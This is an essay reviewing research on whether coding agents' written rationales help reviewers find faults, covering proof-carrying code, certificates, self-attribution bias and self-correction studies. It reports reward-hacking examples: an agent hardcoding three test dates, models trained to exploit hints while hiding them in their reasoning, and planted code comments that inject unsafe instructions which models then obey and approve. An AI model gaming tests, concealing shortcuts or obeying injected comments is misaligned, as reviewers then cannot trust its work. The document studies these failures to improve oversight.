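Harry Mayne and colleagues argue the opposite in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave a predictor a question and a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and tested how well the predictor could guess the model's answer to an altered version of the question. Across 18 models and about 7,000 altered questions on health, business and ethics, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictor's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. For instance, closing 25% of the gap would raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%. A model's own explanations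 also helped more than explanations of its answers by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't work out. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

This makes it hard to argue that models' reasons are pure invention. But we can predict a model's behavior without catching its mistakes, because a model that truthfully explains the wrong rule it is using, and keeps using it, is also predictable.

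Most of these studies also examine text that a model wrote before or along with its answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that such text is most trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to work the problem out in writing. They distinguish reasoning that serves as computation from reasoning that serves as rationalization. A rationale written after the last edit can't have contributed to the change, so this argument gives no reason to trust it.

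### A sound defence can have a false history

A good reply to this view is that a defence can show that a conclusion is right without describing how someone reached it. Archimedes found the volume of a sphere by imagining thin slices of solids balanced on a lever, then published a geometrical proof that doesn't use the lever. The text in which he described the lever was lost for centuries, but mathematicians could still check the proof.

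Claude's account of its addition is similar. It was false as a description of what happened inside the model, but carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that 36 and 59 make 95. Even without knowing anything about the letter (A), a careful enough reader would have found a flaw in Turpin's biased explanations, because an argument for a wrong answer has to contain a mistake or a gap somewhere.

So a rationale can misstate why the agent made the change or how the code behaves, and these two failures are largely unrelated. False statements about the code matter more for finding errors. The Redis agent apparently believed that the loader would call its new method, so even a perfectly faithful account would have repeated the mistake. Much of the evidence for the advocacy view shows that people and models are unreliable about their own motives, which a reviewer often doesn't need to know.

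However, the reply works best for proofs, and few rationales are proofs. A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but with a rationale for a change, the reader usually has to take something on trust. Whether to trust it depends on where it came from. "The loader calls that method" deserves more trust from an agent that has read the loader than from one that has inferred it from a naming pattern. Both agents could write the same sentence, so a reviewer would want to know whether the agent had read the loader.

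Arbitrary choices raise the same problem. Suppose an agent sets a timeout to 30 seconds because that was the first value that made a failing test pass, and then writes that 30 seconds leaves room for slow network connections. That may well be true, but a reviewer who knew how the agent chose the value would see that nobody had considered how long the connections take, and that the number needs a second look.

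How the agent produced its work matters most when it has taken a shortcut. Suppose the tests for a date converter use three dates, and the agent writes code that recognises those three and returns the expected results. It could then truthfully report that the converter passes every test. That would normally be good evidence that the converter works, but here it is no evidence, because the agent built the code from the answers. The reviewer can't know to disregard the tests without knowing how the agent passed them.

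Chen and colleagues tested whether models disclose similar shortcuts. They trained a model in six settings where each question came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and they rewarded the model for giving that answer. The model learned to use the hint on more than 99% of questions. In five of the settings, it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its reasoning traces, and it often argued at length that the wrong answer was correct. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to find a shortcut by reading the rationale. In the date example, the reviewer would do better to check the diff for the three special cases or test a fourth date.

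## The view that only checkable claims find errors

Testing a fourth date shows whether the converter returns the right date, however well the agent argues. People who hold the third view think the whole requirement should work like this. An agent can make almost any change sound right in prose, so they think a justification helps to find errors only where it commits the agent to a claim that evidence could refute. "The converter rejects 30 February" is such a claim, because it could be false and anyone can check it within a minute, whereas "This keeps to the codebase's conventions" commits the agent to very little.

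A checkable claim does no good until somebody checks it, and proposals of this kind differ mainly in how much checking actually happens.

### Proof-carrying code

The strictest version of this view is older than language models. An operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, sometimes has to run code from untrusted sources. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that whoever supplies such code should also supply a formal proof that it is safe, which the kernel can check before running the code.

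In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the kernel's designers first publish a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The code's producer and the kernel each compute the same logical formula from the policy and the code, and a proof of that formula shows that the code obeys the policy. The producer finds a proof, which may take a long time, and sends it with the code. The kernel only has to check that the proof is valid and that it proves the formula the kernel computed itself, so a proof borrowed from another program won't pass. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

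The kernel's owner has to trust the policy and a small amount of checking code, but not the producer's honesty or competence. Necula notes that a simple proof checker takes only a couple of pages.

However, the guarantee covers only safety. One of Necula's examples is a packet filter, which picks out the network traffic that an application needs. A filter with a valid proof can still pick the wrong traffic. To prove that a coding agent's change is right, someone would first have to state the task as precisely as a safety policy, but most tasks are described in a few paragraphs of English. Finding the proofs is also hard. Necula thought his method was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and put more hope in compilers that would generate proofs as they translated code.

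Agents can already work under this arrangement when the task is formal. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool for people who review proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An agent receives a file, a goal and a list of statements that it must not alter, and it returns a revised file. A separate program, the gate, then checks the file. If the agent has altered any of the listed statements, the gate blocks the file and returns a report, and the agent can try again, up to a set number of rounds.

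### Certificates in ordinary language

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tried to get some of this rigour without formal proofs, since translating code from many languages and frameworks into logic is impractical. Their main task gives an agent two patches for the same bug and asks whether the project's tests would give the same results with either one. The agent can search and read the code but can't run it. In the comparison condition, it explains its thinking however it likes and answers yes or no. In the other, it fills in a template that Ugare and Chandra call a certificate:

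1. **Definition.** Two patches are equivalent if every test gives the same result with both.
2. **Premises.** The agent states what each patch modifies and what behaviour the tests check.
3. **Traced execution.** For each test, the agent claims that it will pass or fail with the first patch, gives the path through the code that leads to this result, and does the same for the second patch.
4. **Counterexample.** If the agent thinks the patches differ, it names a test that shows the difference. Otherwise it argues that no such test exists.
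5. **Conclusion.** The agent applies the definition to what it has found.

For example, Django, a framework for building websites, misprinted the two-digit form of years before 1000. The first patch returns `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which appears to pad the year to four digits and keep the last two. The second returns `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`, which divides the year by 100 and keeps the remainder. For the year 476, both seem to give 76. The agent that reasoned freely said so and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

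Python does have a built-in `format` function that behaves this way. But the file that the patch edits defines its own `format` at line 340, and Python uses a file's own definitions before its built-in ones. Django's `format` expects a date, so when it receives the number 476, it tries to read the number's day and the program crashes. The agent with the template looked up the definition, found Django's `format`, and gave a counterexample, the test for years before 1000, which fails with the first patch and passes with the second. The agent that answered in free form had guessed what the function does from its name, much as the Redis agent did with Flipt's loader.

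Ugare and Chandra tested Claude Opus 4.5 under both conditions on 170 pairs of patches they had chosen to be hard. The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and the average number of steps from about 10 to about 28.

The template mostly reduced false alarms. The published percentages fit a set of 100 pairs that behave the same and 70 that don't. The agent wrongly reported a difference in 22 of the 100 matching pairs without the template and in 7 with it. It found 55 of the 70 real differences without the template and 58 with it. For someone who wants certificates to expose errors, finding three more is a small improvement for nearly three times the work. The experiment also had no agent that took 28 steps without a template, so some of the benefit may come from reading more code.

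The template's benefit varied with the task and the model. Opus 4.5 compared 200 randomly chosen patches, half of them wrong, with known correct solutions, and the template raised its accuracy from 87% to 93%. But the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from the template in answering questions about code, and did slightly worse with it at finding the faulty lines in a sample of Java bugs.

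Ugare and Chandra say that an agent using the template can't skip cases or make unsupported claims, but their own analysis of the remaining errors shows agents doing both. Some assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. Others guessed from a function's name because its source wasn't available, or noticed a real difference between the patches and dismissed it. Asked whether a program needed to check for an empty directory setting, one agent traced five functions, found a case where the setting could be empty, and answered that the check was necessary. It had missed later code that already handled the case, and its thorough trace made it more confident in the wrong answer.

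These errors are possible because nothing checks the certificate. An agent can write a false trace in a template as easily as in a paragraph, and the experiments scored only the final answer.

### Letting a program grade the evidence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, take the grading away from the model. Every agent has a harness, the ordinary program that carries out the model's tool calls. In their system, the model proposes entries for a certificate, and the harness decides whether to accept each one and gives every part of the certificate one of four grades:

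- *Open* means that there is no usable entry yet.
- *Filled* means that the model has written something but pointed to no source.
- *Cited* means that the entry refers to a file and line that exist.
- *Witnessed* means that the harness itself ran something and recorded the result.

When the model proposes a verdict, the harness compares it with the certificate. It blocks a verdict that a patch is sound if the model has already recorded a failing test, and it blocks any verdict while a required analysis is unfinished. Only a run by the harness counts as a witnessed result, so it isn't enough for the model to write "I reproduced the crash". Accepting a patch also takes more work than rejecting one, because the model has to make the best case for rejecting it, recheck the result it is least sure of, and account for any tests it didn't trace.

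He and colleagues tested this on 128 patches from a benchmark called SWE-bench-Live, half of which passed their tests. The agents had to predict the outcome without running anything. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of faulty patches that an agent rejects with the share of its rejections that are right. For GLM-5, a model with public weights, F1 rose from 0.256 to 0.543. That sounds impressive, but an agent that rejected all 128 patches would score 0.667, so accuracy is a safer guide:

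| Model | Plain agent | Ugare and Chandra's certificate | Agentic Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| GLM-5 | 54.7% | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.7% | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 6.2% | 4.7% | 42.7% |

Qwen3's figures are low because it usually failed to reach a verdict, which counted as a wrong answer, so the other rows are more informative. The prose certificate did no better than the plain agent with any of the models. Those two columns come from single runs, and the task is harder than comparing two patches, but they show no sign of the ten-point gain that Ugare and Chandra found. The graded version helped the two middling models by six to eight points. For Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the test, He and colleagues claim no effect. On a second, harder set of patches, GLM-5 with the full system was right 51% of the time, about the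 rate expected from guessing. The gains don't seem to come from extra turns, because they remained when the researchers limited the system to as many turns as the plain agent had used.

He and colleagues also tested versions of the system with different components, using GLM-5 on the SWE-bench-Live patches. Ugare and Chandra's certificate gave an F1 of 0.268. When the harness also stored the model's entries and listed what was still missing, with the same template and no gate on the verdict, F1 was 0.301, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Redesigning the template and adding a gate raised F1 to 0.383. Most of the improvement to that point came with this step, but the two changes were made together, so their effects can't be separated. Later additions, including the extra work required before accepting a patch, raised F1 to 0.543. When the task was to find the lines responsible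 for a failing test, most of the improvement came from storing the entries, and the gate added little.

For these verdicts, the model needed evidence only at the *cited* grade. The harness confirms that the cited file and line exist, but not that the code there does what the model says. In the Django case, an agent could cite the exact line where the first patch calls `format` and falsely claim that the call pads the year to four digits. Xu and colleagues describe a program that checks whether an uploaded file is a .png image but saves the file even when it fails the check. An agent could cite that check accurately and still be wrong to conclude from it that the program is safe. Requiring citations may still help, since an agent usually has to open a file to cite a line in it, and a reader then knows where to look.

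*Witnessed* evidence is much stronger. In another experiment, the agent received 142 small programs with a known fault that could make them crash, and 142 corrected versions. It had to supply code to trigger the crash, and the harness ran that code. The harness confirmed the fault in all 142 faulty programs. The agent also tried to crash 138 of the corrected programs, but every attempt failed. A reader who saw only the agent's arguments could easily have believed some of them.

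A run can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none. He and colleagues also gave the agent 475 automatic warnings about possible crashes in real projects. It confirmed 293, compared with 253 for an agent with an ordinary command line. The remaining 182 may be false warnings or real faults that the agent didn't trigger.

### Explanations that a computer can check

A computer can also check an explanation that an agent has already written in plain English. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had a model translate such explanations into logical statements, for example that the value of one variable flows into another at a certain line. A logic program then checked whether the agent's conclusion followed. On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, the agent gave eight wrong answers, and the checker caught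 six. It also rejected three of the 12 right answers.

In one of the errors the checker caught, the agent had assumed that two functions, `has_value` and `IsEmpty`, were exact opposites, citing "common C++ programming patterns". The checker treats functions with different names as different, whatever their names suggest, which exposed this mistake but can also cause false alarms. It tests only whether the conclusion follows from the statements. Sistla and colleagues leave checking whether the statements are true of the code to later work, and the Redis agent's error was a statement that was false of the code.

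*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) turns the explanation into a test. From a bug report, the system writes a *property-based test*, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs. For a bug in SymPy, an algebra library, the rule was that applying one function to the result of another should produce a number for any whole number in a certain range. A patch that still breaks the rule hasn't fixed the bug.

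The tests rejected 105 of 245 wrong patches from another coding agent, more than twice as many as the better of two rival methods. They also rejected 19 of 151 correct patches. Overall, 62% of the patches were wrong, compared with 85% of those that failed the tests and still 51% of those that passed. Kang and colleagues examined why the other 140 wrong patches passed. In 53 cases, the test checked only that an error no longer occurred, so any patch that suppressed the error would pass. In 51, the bug report didn't fully specify the correct behaviour. In the rest, the developers' own fix went beyond the reported problem.

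The everyday form of this idea is Willison's rule that a test should fail if someone reverts the change, which screens out tests that would pass whatever the change did. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to patches by an agent running on GPT-5.4. A model wrote a test for each patch, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the original code. Patches that failed one of these tests were faulty 82% of the time, but those that passed were sound only 30% of the time.

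Those figures look lopsided because 74% of the patches in the set were faulty. A failed test raised the chance of a fault from 74% to 82%, and a passed test raised the chance that the patch was sound from 26% to 30%. The comparison is rough, because the automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 patches, and the share of faulty patches among those 36 may have been different. Still, neither result should change a reviewer's mind much. The researchers found that some of the tests demanded too much and others too little.

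Evidence can also go out of date. *Assay* (2026) describes automatic checks that reject a claim if its evidence is older than the latest edit or covers the edited module but not the modules that depend on it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out that even a correct test can belong to the wrong version of the code.

### What a rationale adds to a test

Even if running the code is what finds the error, a rationale can help by narrowing down the many possible checks to run. The Redis rationale did this by naming the loader.

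An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how much it can help to tell a model where to look. They took correct patches and removed one essential piece from each, leaving code that still ran. On 15 of these patches, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the faults, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, caught 7%. When the researchers told them which piece was missing, both models caught all 15.

However, the researchers knew that the pointer was right. In another test, GPT-4.1 reviewed 32 real submissions with unchecked, organised notes on what each patch covered and what it might lack. Seeing only the patches, it had caught 27% of the faults and raised almost no false alarms. The notes made it suspicious of nearly everything, so it caught 91% of the faults but also rejected 86% of the sound patches. On a larger set, GPT-4.1 judged every patch correctly once it also saw the results of the project's official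 tests. Those same tests defined which patches counted as correct, so this result shows only that the model could use a reliable check when it had one.

An explanation can do more than help choose a test. Kang and colleagues turned their checked explanations back into plain English and gave them to a second coding agent. The agent produced at least one patch that passed the developers' test for 58% of bugs, up from 44%. They didn't try giving it the test alone, so the explanations may not account for all of the increase.

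Some claims, such as "No other part of the program relies on the old behaviour", are also hard to confirm by running code. A single failure would refute this claim, but no reasonable number of passing tests would establish it. The best evidence available may be a list of the places where the agent looked.

A more serious difficulty is that a rationale describes what a change does and may not mention what is missing. Every claim in it could then pass checking even though the change is wrong. Of the 101 faulty submissions in Guo and colleagues' main set, 76 left something out. For this kind of fault, someone other than the agent has to decide which claims the rationale must include, as He and colleagues do when they require an entry for each test in a sample.

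### Verifying a patch and defending one

The agents in both certificate studies judged patches they hadn't just written, and could decide either way. An agent that has to justify its own change starts from the conclusion that the change is correct. Given Ugare and Chandra's template, it would probably go straight to the part arguing that no counterexample exists. Even agents with no change to defend made mistakes there. Using the template, Opus 4.5 judged 12 of the 70 non-equivalent pairs to be equivalent.

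*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that agents writing patches reasoned about how the code behaves in 67% of their runs, and more often on harder problems. This reasoning correlated strongly with success, so tracing code may help the agents that write it too. But the agents did this reasoning while they could still edit, and the correlation doesn't show that the reasoning caused the success.

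How well the certificate results carry over probably depends on who does the checking. A harness that runs a program gets the same result whether the agent is reviewing the code or defending it, so *witnessed* evidence should remain reliable. A claim with only a citation still depends on the model's reading of the code, and the agent that made a faulty change may already have misread that code once.

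An agent that writes its own tests also chooses what gets tested. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, the task was to make a Django database search option, `__isnull`, reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a condition that rejects values not in `(True, False)`, along with a test of the new behaviour. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the condition lets it through, and the patch failed the project's official test. An agent that believes its condition already rejects 1 has little reason to test that value.

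## Can an author judge its own work?

An agent that wrongly believes its condition rejects the number 1 may keep that belief when asked to explain the change. If explaining exposes mistakes, it should weaken the belief. If late justification is advocacy, the agent will defend the belief. Researchers can test this by showing judges the same work and changing only who appears to have written it. A judge who finds faults in a stranger's work but misses the same faults in their own has the skill to find them but isn't applying it to their own work.

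### People and their own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by having 237 people solve five short logic problems and write down why each answer was right. The participants then saw every problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and with another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers falsely told people who had been wrong that they had given the right answer, and people who had been right that they had given a common wrong one. The argument supposedly from another participant was the one they had written themselves a few minutes earlier.

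Forty-seven percent of the participants didn't notice, and 56% of them rejected their own argument. Those who didn't notice rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart.

A second experiment, with 174 people, comes closer to a required rationale. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. The researchers made the swap only after that. Participants who missed the swap had changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones while justifying them. When they later judged their own arguments, believing they were someone else's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. As flags for wrong answers, the changes have an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. The later rejections have an AUROC of 0.63, which is still modest,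 and they raise many false alarms.

These figures leave out everyone who reported noticing the trick, and those people had answered correctly more often. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The swap also made people believe they had given a different answer, so they disagreed with the argument's conclusion as well as not recognising the argument as theirs. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement matters, since people also go easy on other people's arguments when they agree with the conclusion. A reviewer who initially assumes a patch is fine may therefore be as lax as its author.

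### The same patch in three places

With a language model, researchers can change where a piece of work appears without changing anything else. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each with a label showing whether it comes from the user or from the model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software issues and rate their correctness in three arrangements:

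- **Fresh context.** The patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation, and the model rates it.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- **Following turn.** The model writes the patch, and the user then asks for a rating.

The project's tests showed which patches were sound. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn, and 0.92 in the following turn. This means a faulty patch outscored a sound one about 1% of the time in a fresh context and about 11% in the same turn, counting ties as half.

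The fall happened because GPT-5 raised its scores for its own faulty patches more than for its sound ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

Security reviews showed a similar pattern. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments disguised as maintainers' instructions to do something unsafe, then kept the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. The effect appeared in all ten models tested, though not for every model in every task. Having Claude Sonnet 4 reason more didn't consistently reduce the effect.

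Developers could easily miss this problem because they usually test a reviewer on a stored set of patches, which they can label once and reuse, and those patches normally come from people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's own turns, as if Claude had written them, Claude's AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and following-turn arrangements. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that asking the author works well. Once deployed, though, the model would be rating patches it had written itself, and a cutoff chosen on the stored set would let through more faulty patches than expected.

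Claude's ratings of GPT-5's work did not become less accurate, so the comparison also rules out the explanation that follow-up questions raise scores no matter who wrote the patch.

The experiment has important limits. The models wrote each patch in one step, not over a long session with tools. They gave each rating before a brief explanation, so the results don't show what would happen if they had to write a full rationale first. The AUROC of 0.99 also suggests that these patches were unusually easy to judge. A fresh context removes one source of error, but reviewing can still be hard. When agents in a study by He and colleagues reviewed other agents' patches without running them, their accuracy was mostly between 50% and 70%.

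### Telling a model that it is the author

Khullar and colleagues also kept the patch in a user's message and varied whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average scores usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale across these versions. The large shifts appeared only when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation.

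*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rate one another's choices for qualities such as originality and coherence. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own choices once the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. But when the prompt called a set "your own selection" instead of another model's, its score rose by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had actually chosen it.

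The two effects are similar in size. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings and found a small but very consistent effect, whereas Khullar and colleagues call theirs weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of position. The tasks also differ. Nothing can prove a rating of originality wrong, so a label has more room to sway it. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility, which is the quality most like whether a patch works. They did not test any task with a right answer.

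Hiding the author's name from a reviewing model is easy and may help a little, but having it review the patch outside the author's conversation probably helps more.

### Errors a model would fix for someone else

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked at corrections instead of ratings. Tsui placed the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and let the model continue. The *self-correction blind spot* is the proportion by which the model's success falls when the error is in its own text:

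blind spot = 1 − (success with errors in its own text ÷ success with errors in the user's text)

Across 14 models with public weights, none trained to reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in a user's text would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without further training, so the models were evidently able to correct these errors but usually didn't do so unprompted.

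Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in training. In ordinary collections of model answers, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", because people write and prefer answers without visible mistakes. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains dozens or more. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%, and models trained to reason have little or no blind spot. In two small models, Tsui also found internal activity that tracks whether text comes from the user or the model. Shifting that activity towards the "user" side made the models correct more of their own errors. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that a patch's place in the conversation matters more than a statement about who wrote it.

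Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ, a measure of whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks as the model writes, is at least 1. A word like "Wait" should then remove the blind spot if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But that threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so a word with any effect should remove the blind spot. Their proof also derives the condition with the inequality in one direction and then states it in the other. They report a close match with measured blind spots, but their theory doesn't explain them, and Tsui's account has better support.

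Tsui had planted most of the errors to be sure that the models could fix them, but the result for errors that models made themselves is more important for finished work. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models were therefore able to catch at least that share of their own mistakes. Presenting the rest as someone else's didn't help, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge to recognize them. These were errors in mathematics and matters of fact, and the figures for code could be different.

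### A second look without new evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their own answers in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4 initially answered 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems correctly. Its accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89% after two. It improved only when the researchers used the correct answers to stop it from revising work that was already right. They concluded that models couldn't reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and provide an explanation, which resembles a request for a rationale. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems went from 91.5% to 91%.

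Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models reconsider their answers without tools or feedback. The gains were largest on a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% to 94% on it, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so it gained almost nothing. The study didn't test code. Checking a function against a stated rule is similar to checking a solution to the puzzle, but working out whether a change has left something out may be more like answering the exam questions.

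Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows why a second look tends to help strong models less. If A is the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

When two Llama models in the study revised their answers, each corrected 35% of its wrong ones. The smaller model, working on school mathematics, also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose 25.5 percentage points because only 17% of its first answers were right. The larger model, working on reading comprehension, made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy fell 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right, so even a low error rate affected many answers. At the larger model's rates, revising raises accuracy only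 when first-attempt accuracy is below roughly 87%. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

The same calculation applies to an agent that reopens its finished change. The better it is at the task, the smaller the share of its good changes it can spoil before reopening them does more harm than good. It could avoid spoiling good changes by reporting its doubts instead of acting on them, but someone else would then have to sort the real faults from the false alarms.

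Reasoning models already check their work before they answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of these models wrote after first reaching an answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of these reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Many of the confirmations were justified, since the first answer was often right. Still, the models rarely corrected their own mistakes, even though reasoning models do well on Tsui's planted errors. Unlike a planted error, which the model might never have made, its own first answer follows from reasoning it has just produced.

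### The author, a fresh copy or a different model

In practice, a developer can ask the author to review its change in the same conversation, give the change to the same model in a new one, or use another model. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared the first two on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five planted errors in each:

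| Who reviewed the work | Planted errors found | Reports matching a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy, seeing only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Author, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh copy, also seeing the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Author, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh copy that saw only the work clearly beat an author reviewing for the second time, but its lead over a single review by the author could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that lead as a finding, but Song withdrew the claim after rechecking the records and excluding one run because most of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had produced the results file.

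This isn't strong evidence against Khullar and colleagues, because Song planted the errors. The author was looking for mistakes it hadn't made, much like Claude rating GPT-5's patches, and such a test can miss the effect.

For a developer who has been asking the author for a verdict, the easiest improvement is therefore to ask the same question in a new conversation. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the model has to read everything again. A fresh copy also has the same knowledge and habits as the author. If the Redis agent assumed that the loader calls every validate method because such code usually does, a fresh copy could easily assume the same. It would have no earlier claim to defend, but it would still have to open the loader to check.

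A different model might not share the assumption. Khullar and colleagues found that models inflated their ratings of code mostly when judging their own work, so a different model should avoid that too. But none of these experiments shows that a different model finds more real faults than a fresh copy does. When Guo and colleagues had six models review patches by other agents, larger models weren't consistently better reviewers.

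### What only the author knows

The author's conversation contains information that the patch lacks, including which files the agent opened, which tests it ran, which fixes it tried and abandoned, and which parts of the task it skipped. In Song's experiment, the author found 18% of the errors concerning whether the work would suit its intended setting, and the fresh copy found 13%. Song didn't test that difference, and it may be due to chance. But in the Redis case, such information could help a reviewer, because a record of the files the agent opened would show whether it ever read the loader, and the diff doesn't.

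A reviewer other than the author can also use this information. Khullar and colleagues' remedy is to copy the transcript and the action to be judged into a new context, where a fresh copy of the model reads the history as material to examine and not as its own earlier turns. But the transcript includes the author's reasoning, which may persuade the reviewer as it persuaded the author. A developer could instead pass on only the record of commands and files, or ask the author for a short list of what it did not check. The agent can write "I did not open the loader" without first recognising that its change is wrong, and a reviewer would then know where to start.

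## Asking for a defence or asking for faults

A developer can ask an agent why its change is right or what might be wrong with it. If explaining exposes mistakes, both questions should help, because both make the agent go back over its reasoning. If an agent justifying finished work is just arguing for what it has already done, asking for a defence should help little, and asking for faults should help more because the agent then has to argue against its change.

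### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, compared asking people for reasons supporting their answers with asking for reasons against them. They gave 200 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first 30 questions, participants chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. For the next 30, they also wrote down a reason after choosing and before estimating. One group had to write the best reason for their answer, another the best reason against it, and a third group had to write both.

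| Reason required | Overconfidence (points), without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Against the answer | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between people's estimates and how often they were right. It fell among people who wrote reasons against their answer, and this is the only statistically significant change in the table.

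People who wrote supporting reasons chose an answer and then defended it, much as an agent does when it writes a rationale. Writing the reasons made almost no difference. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people think of supporting reasons anyway, so asking for one adds nothing. The result counts against the view that explaining exposes mistakes, although giving a reason for placing the Sabines in Rome is different from explaining a mechanism step by step. It doesn't fully support the advocacy view either, because defending an answer didn't make people any surer of it.

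Participants found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people who were asked for an opposing reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. When people had to write one of each, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. A developer who asks for a rationale that also mentions any weaknesses, as Google's guide does, may likewise get weaknesses that only qualify the rationale.

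In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 68 people had to list every reason they could find for and against both options before choosing an answer. Their overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. They also answered slightly more questions correctly, though that could be chance. But their confidence in a particular answer depended on the strength of the reasons for it (a correlation of 0.66 for the first reason listed) and not at all on the strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues think that having to produce objections makes people less confident in general, but that people still rank their answers by the supporting evidence. If so, the exercise makes people's estimates more realistic without helping them identify which answers are wrong.

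A specific instruction to consider the other side seems to work better than a general one to be careful. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. For the Redis change, the equivalent prompt would be "Suppose the loader never calls this method" rather than "Check your work carefully".

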